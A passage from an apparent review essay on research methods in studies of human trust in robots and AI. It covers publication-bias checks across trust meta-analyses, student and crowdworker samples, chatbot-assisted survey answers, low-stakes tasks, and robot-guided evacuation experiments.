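By convention, a result is considered safe from publication bias if its fail-safe N exceeds 5k + 10, where k is the number of effects. Xu and colleagues obtained an N of 4,066, compared it with thresholds of 355 and 295, and concluded that their analysis "presented no publication bias." The threshold of 355 equals 5 × 69 + 10, and 69 is the number of effects on trust and social presence combined, so Xu and colleagues seem to have run one test for both outcomes. Recalculating N for trust alone from their appendix gives about 1,160, still far above the threshold of 230.

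But a large fail-safe N does not show that bias is absent. Fifty published experiments from the invented literature would have a fail-safe N of about 1,100, over four times the threshold, even though their average effect is about 70% too high. Only about 134 experiments would have gone unpublished. Fail-safe N concerns whether the effect differs from zero, so a real effect can pass easily even when its estimated size is badly wrong.

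Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction*, rejected fail-safe N because it does not directly account for the size of the observed effects or how much they vary, and because different versions of it give very different results.

A selection model describes the publication filter itself. The analyst assumes that significant results are always published and that other results are published with some lower probability, then finds the average effect, variation between studies and publication probability that together best fit the published results. That assumption matches the invented example, where the lower probability was one in five, so with several hundred studies the model could recover both that probability and the true effect. With few studies, the estimates depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions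 about the filter.

### Why a clean result is weak reassurance

Suppose an analyst has ten published experiments on the robot's voice, with between 20 and 60 people per group. The filter would inflate the average effect to 0.34 in the smallest studies and 0.31 in the largest. Egger's slope would be about 0.24, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the test would detect the bias barely more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. When all the studies are small, the filter exaggerates their effects by similar amounts, so the funnel plot looks symmetrical but is centered on an inflated value.

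A selection model would do little better. About four of the ten published experiments should be significant if the true effect is 0.2 and the filter operates, compared with about three if the true effect is 0.33 and there is no filter. A difference of one study is too small to distinguish these explanations.

This rules out a useful test for many of the factors in trust research, including robot performance in the 2011 experiments and half of the factors in Yu's thesis. Xu and colleagues had only six to eight effects for most kinds of cue.

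Strong heterogeneity can make a funnel plot misleading even when there are many studies. It adds scatter, which can hide the gap left by unpublished studies, and it can make the plot lopsided even when no studies are missing. For example, Xu and colleagues found that social cues affected trust more when the robot was physically present. Laboratory studies with a real robot tend to be smaller than online studies, so small studies could show larger effects even if researchers had published everything.

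Hancock's team seems to have dropped the minus signs from the differences in its 2011 experimental results. Absolute differences tend to be larger in small studies by chance alone, so the funnel plot would look biased whether or not any studies were missing.

Xu and colleagues printed nearly every effect in an appendix, so anyone can run Egger's regression on their trust data. Across the 35 effects with figures, the slope is 0.49 with a standard error of 0.56, so the asymmetry is not significant. Correction lowers the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.13, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.25. This calculation is not in their article, and it treats effects from the same participants as independent. The test establishes little, because the data are consistent both with no bias and with a bias that accounts for nearly the whole average.

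### What the trust meta-analyses did

| Meta-analysis | Checks for missing results | Conclusion about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, 2011 | Search of dissertations and Army reports; requests to experts; no statistical test in the method or results | None |
| Schaefer and colleagues, 2016 | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2021 | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
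| Esterwood and colleagues, 2021 | Funnel plot judged by eye | Moderate bias toward positive results; no correction |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2023 | None in the abstract; peer-reviewed articles and proceedings only | None in the abstract |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Funnel plots; fail-safe N; two treatments of results without figures; peer-reviewed work only | No publication bias |
| McKenna and colleagues, 2024 | No bias test in the method or results | None |
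| Atf and Lewis, 2025 | Funnel plot judged by eye | Minimal bias |

Abstracts rarely have room to report checks for publication bias, so the entries for Schaefer, Kaplan and the 2021 update don't rule out that those teams ran some. The 2011 search was a sensible precaution, and the analysis included a doctoral dissertation and a master's thesis. But the search could find only work that someone had written up, which excludes many abandoned experiments.

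Esterwood and colleagues found the clearest sign of publication bias. They pooled 26 studies of whether personality predicts acceptance of robots, and defined acceptance broadly enough to include trust. Their funnel plot had too many positive correlations. They judged the bias moderate but did not correct their average correlation of 0.14 for it.

MacDorman's 2015 study supplied 571 of the 1,611 participants, and without it the average correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.21. These figures imply that MacDorman's study found a correlation of about 0.01, while the other 25 studies, with about 42 people each, averaged 0.21. Selective publication of significant results would produce this pattern. Esterwood and colleagues treated the large study as a possible outlier but kept it because they considered the shift minimal. It could instead be the most accurate study in the collection, but its participants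 or robots may also have differed from the rest, and one large study can't settle which explanation is right.

Atf and Lewis's results support a stronger case for minimal bias than their funnel plot alone provides. When small studies exaggerate an effect, the random-effects average is usually higher than the fixed-effect one, but theirs was slightly lower. Their published test statistic also implies about 35,000 participants, or roughly 390 per study. A study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.2 about 98% of the time, so few results would be missing even if only significant ones were published. This argument is weaker if a few huge surveys supplied most of the participants, and it doesn't cover researchers who measured trust in several ways and reported only the best result.

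McKenna and colleagues did not test for publication bias, but their table of 36 effects allows a rough check. The eleven effects from samples of fewer than 30 people have a median of 0.12, and the five from samples of at least 100 have a median of 0.50. Publication bias would normally produce larger effects in the smaller samples. However, four of the five large samples come from Hafızoğlu and Sen, whose experiments may have had strong effects. By a rough calculation, more than half of the 36 effects were not significant on their own.

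Published null results suggest that publication bias may be milder in research on trust in robots than in fields where every paper depends on one hypothesis. Trust is often one of several outcomes in a paper about something else, such as a new way of moving a robot arm, so researchers can publish the paper even if trust doesn't change. But when trust is a secondary outcome, it is also easier to leave out of the paper or mention without figures, as happened in the robot arm study. This defense of the field therefore applies to unpublished studies, but not to trust results that are missing or incomplete in published papers.

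The size of the publication bias in the best-known averages is unknown. In research on explanations of AI, suppression of non-significant studies is probably a minor problem. For trust in robots, neither the 2011 estimate of 0.71 nor the more recent 0.36 was corrected for publication bias, and the studies are too small and varied to allow a reliable correction. Subtracting a standard amount from every estimate would be wrong, because the bias probably differs from factor to factor.

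### Preregistration and open data

Researchers can prevent some results from going unreported by preregistering their studies, which means publishing a dated plan of their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. Readers can then check whether the paper left out a planned measure of trust. A preregistered study may still go unpublished, but there will be a public record that it was planned.

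In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, which removes the incentive to produce a significant result. Open data mainly help with missing statistics, because an analyst can use the data to calculate an effect size that the paper doesn't report.

The meta-analyses of trust by Hancock and colleagues, Esterwood and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, McKenna and colleagues, and Atf and Lewis don't report how many of their primary studies were preregistered, were registered reports or shared their data. Without that information, readers can't compare the preregistered studies with the rest, which would test for bias more directly than a funnel plot.

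The meta-analysts vary in how much they share. McKenna and colleagues posted their analysis script in a public repository and printed all their effect sizes. Xu and colleagues printed most of theirs but offered the full dataset only on request. Even a printed table of effect sizes lets readers find a substituted study or run a test that the original team did not.

Registered reports could also show how large the bias is. Suppose the published average for some factor is 0.34 and the true average is 0.20. If the true effect were the same in every study, eight registered reports with 200 people each would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If true effects varied as much as in McKenna and colleagues' data without the four outliers, the same chance would require about 26 reports. With the outliers included, it would require about 120, more than five times the number of studies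 in their meta-analysis.

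## Students and online crowdworkers as participants

Registered reports would complete the record of findings, but most participants would still be students or crowdworkers paid small amounts to complete online studies on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Few of the experiments include trained operators, such as pilots and radiologists. This hardly affects some pooled estimates, but it matters a great deal where operators may respond differently to the factor that the researchers varied.

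### Who takes part

*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) examines 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. WEIRD describes people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

| Characteristic | Studies that report it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 259 | 203 of 272 locations were Western |
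| Nationality | 74 | 7,902 of 9,977 participants were Western |
| Education | 270 | Participants were highly educated in 239 studies |
| Average age | 391 | The average was 24 or lower in 134 studies |
| Familiarity with computers or robots | 323 | 58 studies included regular or experienced users of technology; 14 included novices or non-users |

Americans made up 64% of the participants with a known nationality, about 15 times their share of the world's population. These figures cover all robot research, not only studies of trust, and most papers don't report nationality. Researchers may be more likely to report it when they are comparing countries. If so, participants in the other studies could be even less varied in nationality.

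Research on AI advice also relies on lay people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowdworkers. The average sample of 309 was reasonably large, but in 45% of the experiments the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the papers mention this kind of limitation.

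Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that only 12 of 41 papers tested a system on the domain experts it was meant for. They also report selecting 37 studies, so the 41 probably includes some papers twice, but the share is a little under a third either way.

### Thirty students and a robot dog

The December 2025 experiment *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* is typical of work with physical robots. The researchers wanted to know how construction workers' trust changes when a robot fails and apologizes, but they advertised for participants among students at Virginia Tech. Of the 46 people who were interested, 30 took part, including 16 doctoral students. Their average age was 27, and 23 were men.

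Each participant built a small wall from foam bricks and used a laptop to ask a four-legged robot to fetch the missing bricks. In a second task, the robot went to count the bricks left in storage. The robot first succeeded at each task, then failed as planned, and finally showed a sad face, apologized and asked for another chance. In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale was 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology.

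The researchers acknowledge that their sample does not represent the construction workforce, but they still recommend expressive signals for "younger workers" and proof of performance for "older workers." The younger group had 12 people under 25, and the older group had 10 people over 30 at a university.

Failure probably lowers builders' trust too, but the benefit of the apology is less certain. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes toward robots, trust fell further after the apology in the delivery task. Several of the pessimistic participants said that on a noisy site, under time pressure, they would rather have the robot fix the problem. Five people are too few to establish much, but if builders resemble them, an apology could lower their trust further on a building site even though it helped in the laboratory.

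### Different levels and different effects

If builders trusted the robot 20 points less than the students did at every stage, their trust would be 56.5 after the success and 37.0 after the failure. The drop would be 19.5 points, the same as for the students. A constant gap between two groups cancels out because an experiment measures the difference between conditions. But if builders' trust fell by only 8 points because they are used to machines breaking down, the students' drop would be more than twice the builders'.

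A pooled estimate can hide such a difference. Suppose a factor has an effect of d = 0.6 on crowdworkers and 0.2 on trained operators, and an analyst pools 20 precise studies of crowdworkers with two of operators. With equal weights, the average is 0.56, and the rough prediction interval runs from 0.33 to 0.80, which excludes the true value for operators. The interval describes settings like those already studied, almost all of which involved crowdworkers.

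The choice of participants can change an effect size even if everyone responds the same way. If a better aid raises everyone's trust by 6 points, d is 0.50 among students whose ratings have a standard deviation of 12, and 0.33 in a more varied group with a standard deviation of 18.

A uniform sample affects correlations more. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a sample of 3,242 Americans on Prolific, roughly representative of the population, whose ages had a standard deviation of 15.8 years. Among the Virginia Tech students, it was 5.6. If age and trust correlated at 0.30 in the Prolific sample, the correlation among the students would be only about 0.11 because their ages vary less. With 80% power, detecting a correlation of 0.30 takes about 85 people, and detecting one of 0.11 takes about 640.

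The near-zero results for human factors may partly reflect uniform samples. Yu's pooled correlation between age and trust was −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If all 22 studies had samples as uniform in age as the one at Virginia Tech, that interval would correspond to about −0.19 to 0.11 in the general population. Online samples are more varied, so the correction is probably smaller.

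### Why operators may respond differently

Expertise changes how closely people check a system's output. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals working with AI. The experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the system and reviewed its output critically, while the novices more often copied and pasted, delegated the work and checked it only superficially. An error that a novice overlooks cannot lower the novice's trust, so an experiment on how errors affect trust could find a smaller effect in novices than in experts. The habits that preserved people's understanding also tended to reduce how much of the task they completed.

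Experience with a particular system should also matter, because a regular user learns where it tends to fail. In many experiments, participants have little chance to use this knowledge. In seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI's advice instead of using a working system. Simulation lets the experimenter fix the accuracy and show everyone the same mistakes. But real systems often fail in recognizable ways, for instance on blurred images. If the experimenter scatters the mistakes at random, an experienced user has no pattern to recognize.

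Training may weaken the effect of first impressions. An operator who has learned when to overrule an alarm has less reason to judge it by its voice or appearance, the features that many robot experiments vary.

Accountability could raise or lower trust. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, summarize earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions often tried harder and decided better. They add that trying to anticipate what someone else wants can make decisions worse. A doctor who must justify a diagnosis might check the AI's advice more carefully, or might follow it because overruling it would be harder to defend.

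Crowdworkers often have little reason to check the advice they are given. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) paid its Mechanical Turk participants $1.20 plus five cents for each correct final answer. If 30 seconds of checking raised the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, a participant would earn an average of half a cent for it, or 60 cents an hour. A worker who accepts the advice without checking it may be making a sensible choice, and might still be careful with advice about their own health.

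### Automation bias in crowdworkers and experts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their advice) disagree about this bias. They report that nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing realistic work showed weaker bias or none.

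The review miscounts the studies that found bias. It lists nine, but one appears twice, and the three groups it divides them into add up to ten. Matching the citations gives ten different studies, two of which are missing from the original list.

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in | 5 | 0 |
| Experts on tasks outside their normal work | 2 | 0 |
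| Experts on realistic tasks | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias could come from participants who have no incentive to review the advice. The table is consistent with this, but it doesn't show whether the bias comes from the participants or the tasks, because no study gave crowdworkers a task that mattered to them. The two studies in the middle row are the most informative because their participants, including medical students who labeled articles by topic, had expertise and still showed the bias. This suggests that an expert's advantage may depend on doing familiar work.

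There are too few studies to tell whether unrealistic tasks or crowdworker participants make a finding of bias more likely. All seven studies with unrealistic tasks found bias, compared with three of the seven with realistic tasks, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). All five studies of crowdworkers found bias, compared with five of the nine studies of experts, which would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche note is harder than judging the present and may increase reliance. Studies of experts may also be smaller, since experts are hard to recruit, and small studies are more likely to miss a real bias.

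Low automation bias can reflect general skepticism rather than good judgment. A professional who accepts 40% of both correct and incorrect advice will show less automation bias than a crowdworker who accepts 80% of both, but neither can tell good advice from bad. To distinguish skepticism from skill, researchers also have to measure how often people reject correct advice.

A better test would give experts and crowdworkers the same task and pay some of the crowdworkers enough to make checking worthwhile. If the well-paid crowdworkers caught as many errors as the experts, lack of incentive would be the more likely explanation.

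### Direct comparisons

The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) called it unclear whether findings from crowdworkers would hold for judges or doctors. Few researchers have since given students, crowdworkers and professionals the same trust task.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared lay people with professionals who make forecasts regularly. Lay people generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, but this preference was weaker among people with forecasting expertise. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Expertise therefore changed the effect of the advice's source, on which Yu pooled 31 studies. The professionals' lower accuracy is also a reason not to treat experts' behavior as the correct standard.

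Replacing crowdworkers with professionals would not fix a study that measured only questionnaire answers. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, tested experienced professionals who received AI recommendations with more or less explanation. They reported relying more on the advice when it came with better explanations, but their decisions did not show that they relied on it more.

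Students and crowdworkers can also differ from each other. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), an economics experiment, tested ways of explaining a procedure that matches people to places, such as pupils to schools, with 255 participants on Prolific and 287 in a laboratory at Cornell University. The main results were in the same direction in both groups, but understanding and the other main outcomes started lower on Prolific, and the explanations had smaller effects there. The experiment did not concern trust, but it shows that starting levels and effect sizes can differ between groups even when the overall conclusion is the same.

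Such differences are hard to detect in studies of ordinary size. The explanation-style experiment recruited 95 Mechanical Turk workers, 46 people on campus and 133 psychology undergraduates. Suppose half of each group saw one kind of explanation and half saw another. Comparing the effect among the 95 crowdworkers with the effect among the other 179 people would have 80% power only if the two effects differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in this field. To detect a difference of 0.2, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each pool, which would be impossible for a pool of air traffic controllers. A study that finds no significant difference between students and crowdworkers is therefore weak evidence that they respond alike.

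Comparing groups of studies in a meta-analysis would not solve the problem while so few studies include experts. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.21 across studies, as in McKenna and colleagues' data without the outliers. With 20 studies of lay people and two of experts, the difference between the group averages would have a margin of error of at least ±0.3, even if every study had unlimited participants.

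### Chatbots and automated participants

Researchers who recruit online also have to check whether a person wrote the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. These measures suggested that 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific had used a chatbot, compared with 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so the common safeguard of requiring a high rating did not prevent the problem.

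The method can mislabel people who write their answers in another program, and because the Prolific sample had only 50 people, its figure could be from 3% to 19%. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between the platforms. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues had much more data on Prolific for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% had used ChatGPT in at least one study, it contributed to only 1% of their submissions, with no detectable rise over time. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 people. The true rate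 could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services, or lower, because weekly ChatGPT users are not typical of everyone on Prolific.

Participants' use of AI can also affect trust questionnaires. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions included AI answers to subjective questions, such as those about attitudes, and more than half included AI answers in fixed formats, such as ratings or choices. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers. Participants risked little by using AI, since they received payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and the researchers had made a payment decision.

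If AI-generated answers vary as much as ordinary ones but don't depend on the experimental condition, a share c of them multiplies the effect by 1 − c. A true effect of 0.40 would become 0.396 if 1% of answers were AI-generated, 0.37 at 8% and 0.06 at 84%. An AI that guesses the hypothesis and gives answers that support it would instead inflate the effect.

In surveys, careless answers can create a correlation from nothing. Suppose that perceived reliability and trust are unrelated among attentive people, but 10% of participants rate both two standard deviations higher than everyone else. The correlation becomes

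r = (0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) / (1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) = 0.26

This equals the average correlation in the 2011 robot analysis. If only 1% of participants answered this way, the correlation would be 0.04. Inattentive people and chatbots can both have this effect. Only 67% of the chatbot users passed a reading check that current chatbots answered easily, compared with 91% of the other participants, so Xu and Malkin suspect that many of the chatbot users clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

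Some participants cheat without using a chatbot. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) received 293 submissions on Prolific. The researchers removed 35 for breaking integrity rules, for example by trying to access the answers stored behind the website, and 18 for failing comprehension checks.

A newer concern is software agents that complete a whole study unaided. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study without bot protection that received an alarming number of answers that appeared to come from bots. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of recruitment platforms in which agents made up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. That share may rise. The team that surveyed the 3,242 Americans gave its questionnaire to nine AI agents, 40 times each, to test whether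 its checks would catch them, and concluded that cheap, openly available agents make the problem harder to control.

Researchers often rely on their own impressions to spot AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen some that came from a language model. Most of the 44 had recognized them by their style, and only five had used automated detectors. Researchers can't use style to check a trust score, because the score is a number from 1 to 7.

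AI-generated answers cannot have distorted most of the published averages much, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Yu's search for studies ended in April 2023. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more such answers in surveys conducted after 2022 than in earlier ones, so the risk is mainly to future meta-analyses. Analysts could limit it by recording the platform and date of every online study and checking whether the average changes when recent Mechanical Turk studies are excluded.

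### The case for online samples

Researchers who don't recruit crowdworkers usually recruit students, and online samples are often larger and more varied than campus ones. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, recruited 324 people online to operate a simulated smart home. This let them simultaneously vary how much the home did by itself, how often it acted, and how strongly it went against the user's wishes. The laboratory studies they reviewed had between 14 and 96 students and at most four conditions.

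Online samples also include people of working age. Of the 121 Prolific participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advisers, 65% were 35 or older and about half had no bachelor's degree. Researchers can use a sample like this to detect effects of age or education that they would miss in a class of undergraduates.

Halvachi and colleagues also cite evidence that online data match campus data. In one comparison, Mechanical Turk workers answered at least as consistently as university students. In another, crowdworkers and laboratory participants found many of the same problems with a website. This is reasonable evidence for the platforms of that time, but the website study dates from 2012, and Mechanical Turk has changed a lot since. Consistency is also a weak test, because a person who gives every statement the same high rating is perfectly consistent. The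 crowdworkers in the first comparison were also more inclined to give socially desirable answers, which could raise their trust ratings.

The case for online samples is strongest for products meant for the public. Millions of people use chatbots, shopping assistants and smart thermostats without training or supervision, and many skim the output as crowdworkers do. A carefully screened Prolific sample may resemble these users more closely than a group of experts would, although it leaves out people who rarely go online. This argument does not apply when a hospital wants to know how its radiologists will respond to a new system.

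## Short tasks with little at stake

Many trust experiments end within an hour, and participants lose little or nothing if they rely on a bad system. Even a study that tests a system on trained radiologists can mislead if they spend half an hour on practice images with no patient at risk. The task affects what a trust score measures and partly determines the size of the effects that analysts pool.

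### Trust without risk

Lee and See's definition of trust and the rival definition, a willingness to be vulnerable, both imply that a person could lose something by trusting. McKenna and colleagues infer from these definitions that people can't trust without putting themselves at another's mercy. They also say that robot researchers often mention vulnerability without investigating it. By these definitions, if errors during a session have no consequences, a participant who then rates a baggage-screening aid is only giving an opinion of its accuracy.

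Other researchers define trust without requiring risk. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 peer-reviewed papers from 2012 to mid-2022 on trust that matches what a system can do. It quotes ten definitions of appropriate trust, and none requires the user to have anything to lose. One is the share of tasks in which people followed a model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. A researcher who uses such a definition may find a low-stakes task good enough. But an employer wants to know what operators will do, which depends on what they could lose from an error.

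Suppose that participants use a screening aid that is right either 95% or 70% of the time. Checking an image takes effort worth 3 cents and always reveals the aid's mistakes. A participant who knows the aid's accuracy p and cares only about money will check when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > 3 cents

| Cost of an error | Expected loss without checking, 95% aid | Expected loss without checking, 70% aid | Who checks |
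|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 5 cents | 0.25 cents | 1.5 cents | Nobody |
| 20 cents | 1 cent | 6 cents | Only users of the 70% aid |
| $1 | 5 cents | 30 cents | Everybody |

Participants hold the same beliefs about the aids in every row, but accuracy affects reliance only when an error costs 20 cents. Real people differ, so the effect would rise and fall gradually. Raising the stakes could still strengthen or weaken it, so a low-stakes experiment doesn't always underestimate an effect.

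Participants never interact with the system in many studies, including most of the studies on eerie robots that Alipour and colleagues reviewed. Someone watching a video of a robot loses nothing if the robot makes a mistake.

### The same failure in a game and in an imagined emergency

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers had to find their way out of a virtual office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led them to a corner and stopped. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know that it would.

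In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus in each round. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Each round ended after 60 seconds.

The table covers the 90 people in each experiment who chose the robot in the first round. It shows what they did and said in the second.

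| | After good guidance (30 people) | After a failure (60 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus: used the robot again | 83% | 70% | 13 points |
| Bonus: said they trusted it | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Emergency: used the robot again | 97% | 52% | 45 points |
| Emergency: said they trusted it | 90% | 37% | 53 points |

These percentages come from the counts in the researchers' summary of participants' comments. Their text gives slightly larger differences for the emergency, 47 and 55 points.

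A meta-analyst can convert the effect on robot use to the usual scale with d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, which gives 0.42 for the bonus experiment and 1.82 for the emergency. Similar failures therefore had a small-to-medium effect in one task and a very large one in the other, and a meta-analysis would count both results as evidence on robot performance. The estimate of 1.82 is imprecise (interval about 0.7 to 3.0) because only one person abandoned a robot that had worked well. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the tasks, because the two differences in robot use are 32 points apart, with a margin of error of about 23.

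A questionnaire alone might not have shown this. The failures lowered reported trust in both experiments, and the two drops differed by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 25. In the second round, reported trust also correlated less strongly with using the robot when only a bonus was at stake (0.42) than in the emergency (0.75). In the bonus experiment, 20 of the 60 people whose robot had failed used it again without saying that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason.

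Robinette and colleagues suggest that using money to create risk may be a flawed way to study trust in dangerous situations. However, their two experiments do not isolate the effect of stakes, because participants were not randomly assigned between them and the experiments differed in other ways. In the emergency experiment, the robot had waving arms and a sign, the instructions referred to a "building" instead of a "maze", and the time limit was different. The emergency group in the table also leaves out more of the people who were wary of robots, since 70% of participants chose the robot at the start of that experiment, compared with 85% in the bonus experiment.

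The emergency also put nothing real at risk, since participants were sitting safely at a computer. Those in the bonus experiment believed they could lose money, though the researchers later paid everyone in full. Of the 31 people who went back to a failed robot in the emergency, 13 mentioned curiosity, a motive that would be unlikely in a real fire. The experiments show that a task's story and rules can multiply an effect, but not that real danger would do the same.

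### A staged fire alarm

The same team then tried a more realistic emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people first watched a real robot do an ordinary navigation task, which it did badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. The robot directed people to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it, although there was a doorway marked with exit signs.

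The team also ran small exploratory studies with other kinds of failure. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports Robinette's count that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. If the 42 include the original 26, then 11 of the other 16 followed it. In one of the exploratory studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in. This doesn't show that most of them followed the robot, because anyone who stood still and waited for instructions would also fit that description.

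The team had expected a different result. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), which tested apologies and promises in a simulated evacuation, they wrote that even one mistake could cause a large loss of trust. In the online emergency, 52% of people went back to a robot that had failed, whereas all 13 people in the live emergency followed one. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about once in 1,700 comparisons.

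Participants may have followed the robot for several reasons. Robinette's team suggested that it became an "authority figure" under time pressure, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that people who feel in danger may rely more on a robot, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. Participants may also have guessed that the alarm was part of the study and followed the robot to cooperate with the researchers, trusting them not to let anyone get hurt. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency when people know they are in an experiment.

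The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because everyone in it experienced the alarm. To test whether danger makes people follow a faulty robot, researchers would need a second group who saw the same failure and received the same directions without an alarm. The online and live studies also differed in procedure as well as realism. Online participants were asked explicitly whether they wanted the robot's help, while live participants met a robot that was already giving directions.

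The sample is too small to rule out a real effect of failure. All 13 people who had seen the robot fail followed it, but the true rate among such people could be as low as 75%. The difference between the two groups was zero, with a 95% interval from about −23 to 23 percentage points. This excludes a drop of 45 points, as in the online emergency, but not one of 15 or 20. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as calling the result "preliminary evidence" that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or make clear when they are malfunctioning.

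This experiment would have almost no influence on a meta-analysis. When everyone in both groups does the same thing, the odds ratio is undefined, so analysts often add 0.5 to each count. Here, that gives d = 0 with a variance of 1.26. A typical effect in the 2011 robot experiments had a variance of 0.07, so a fixed-effect model would give it 18 times as much weight.

### Simulated, filmed and live robots

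Some cleaner comparisons of simulated and live robots don't measure trust. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016) tested whether people understood a robot's directions. Online, 64 people watched animated robots and another 64 watched videos of real ones. Another 48 people saw the robots in person at Georgia Tech. Each participant watched one robot signal four instructions and said what each one meant. Results were similar across the three settings for every design except a robot with two arms and no screen.

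This is good evidence that researchers can test the clarity of a robot's gestures online. It is weaker evidence about trust, since a person can understand a gesture equally well on a screen and still be less willing to obey it. Robinette and colleagues expected such a difference and describe an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to carry out odd requests, such as throwing textbooks in the trash, when the robot appeared on video. In another study, people rated physically present robots as better coaches than virtual or filmed ones. But a third study found little difference between people's reactions to a robot that approached them and their reactions to a film of one approaching an actor.

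A robot's physical presence may matter more for compliance than for understanding. Xu and colleagues found that social cues affect trust more when the robot is physically present, which suggests that screen-based studies can understate some effects. No standard correction exists for this. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulation findings with physical robots.

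### Failures every few minutes

Experimenters also make systems fail much more often than many real ones do. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) analyzed data from 70 students who used a driving simulator for about 30 minutes. They played Tetris while the car drove itself, and they rated their trust every 25 seconds. The session included eight events that could require the student to take over. For one group, the car handled all eight correctly. For another, four of its eight warnings were false alarms, and for a third, it missed four of the eight hazards. If a student did not take over in time after a warning, an emergency stop prevented a collision.

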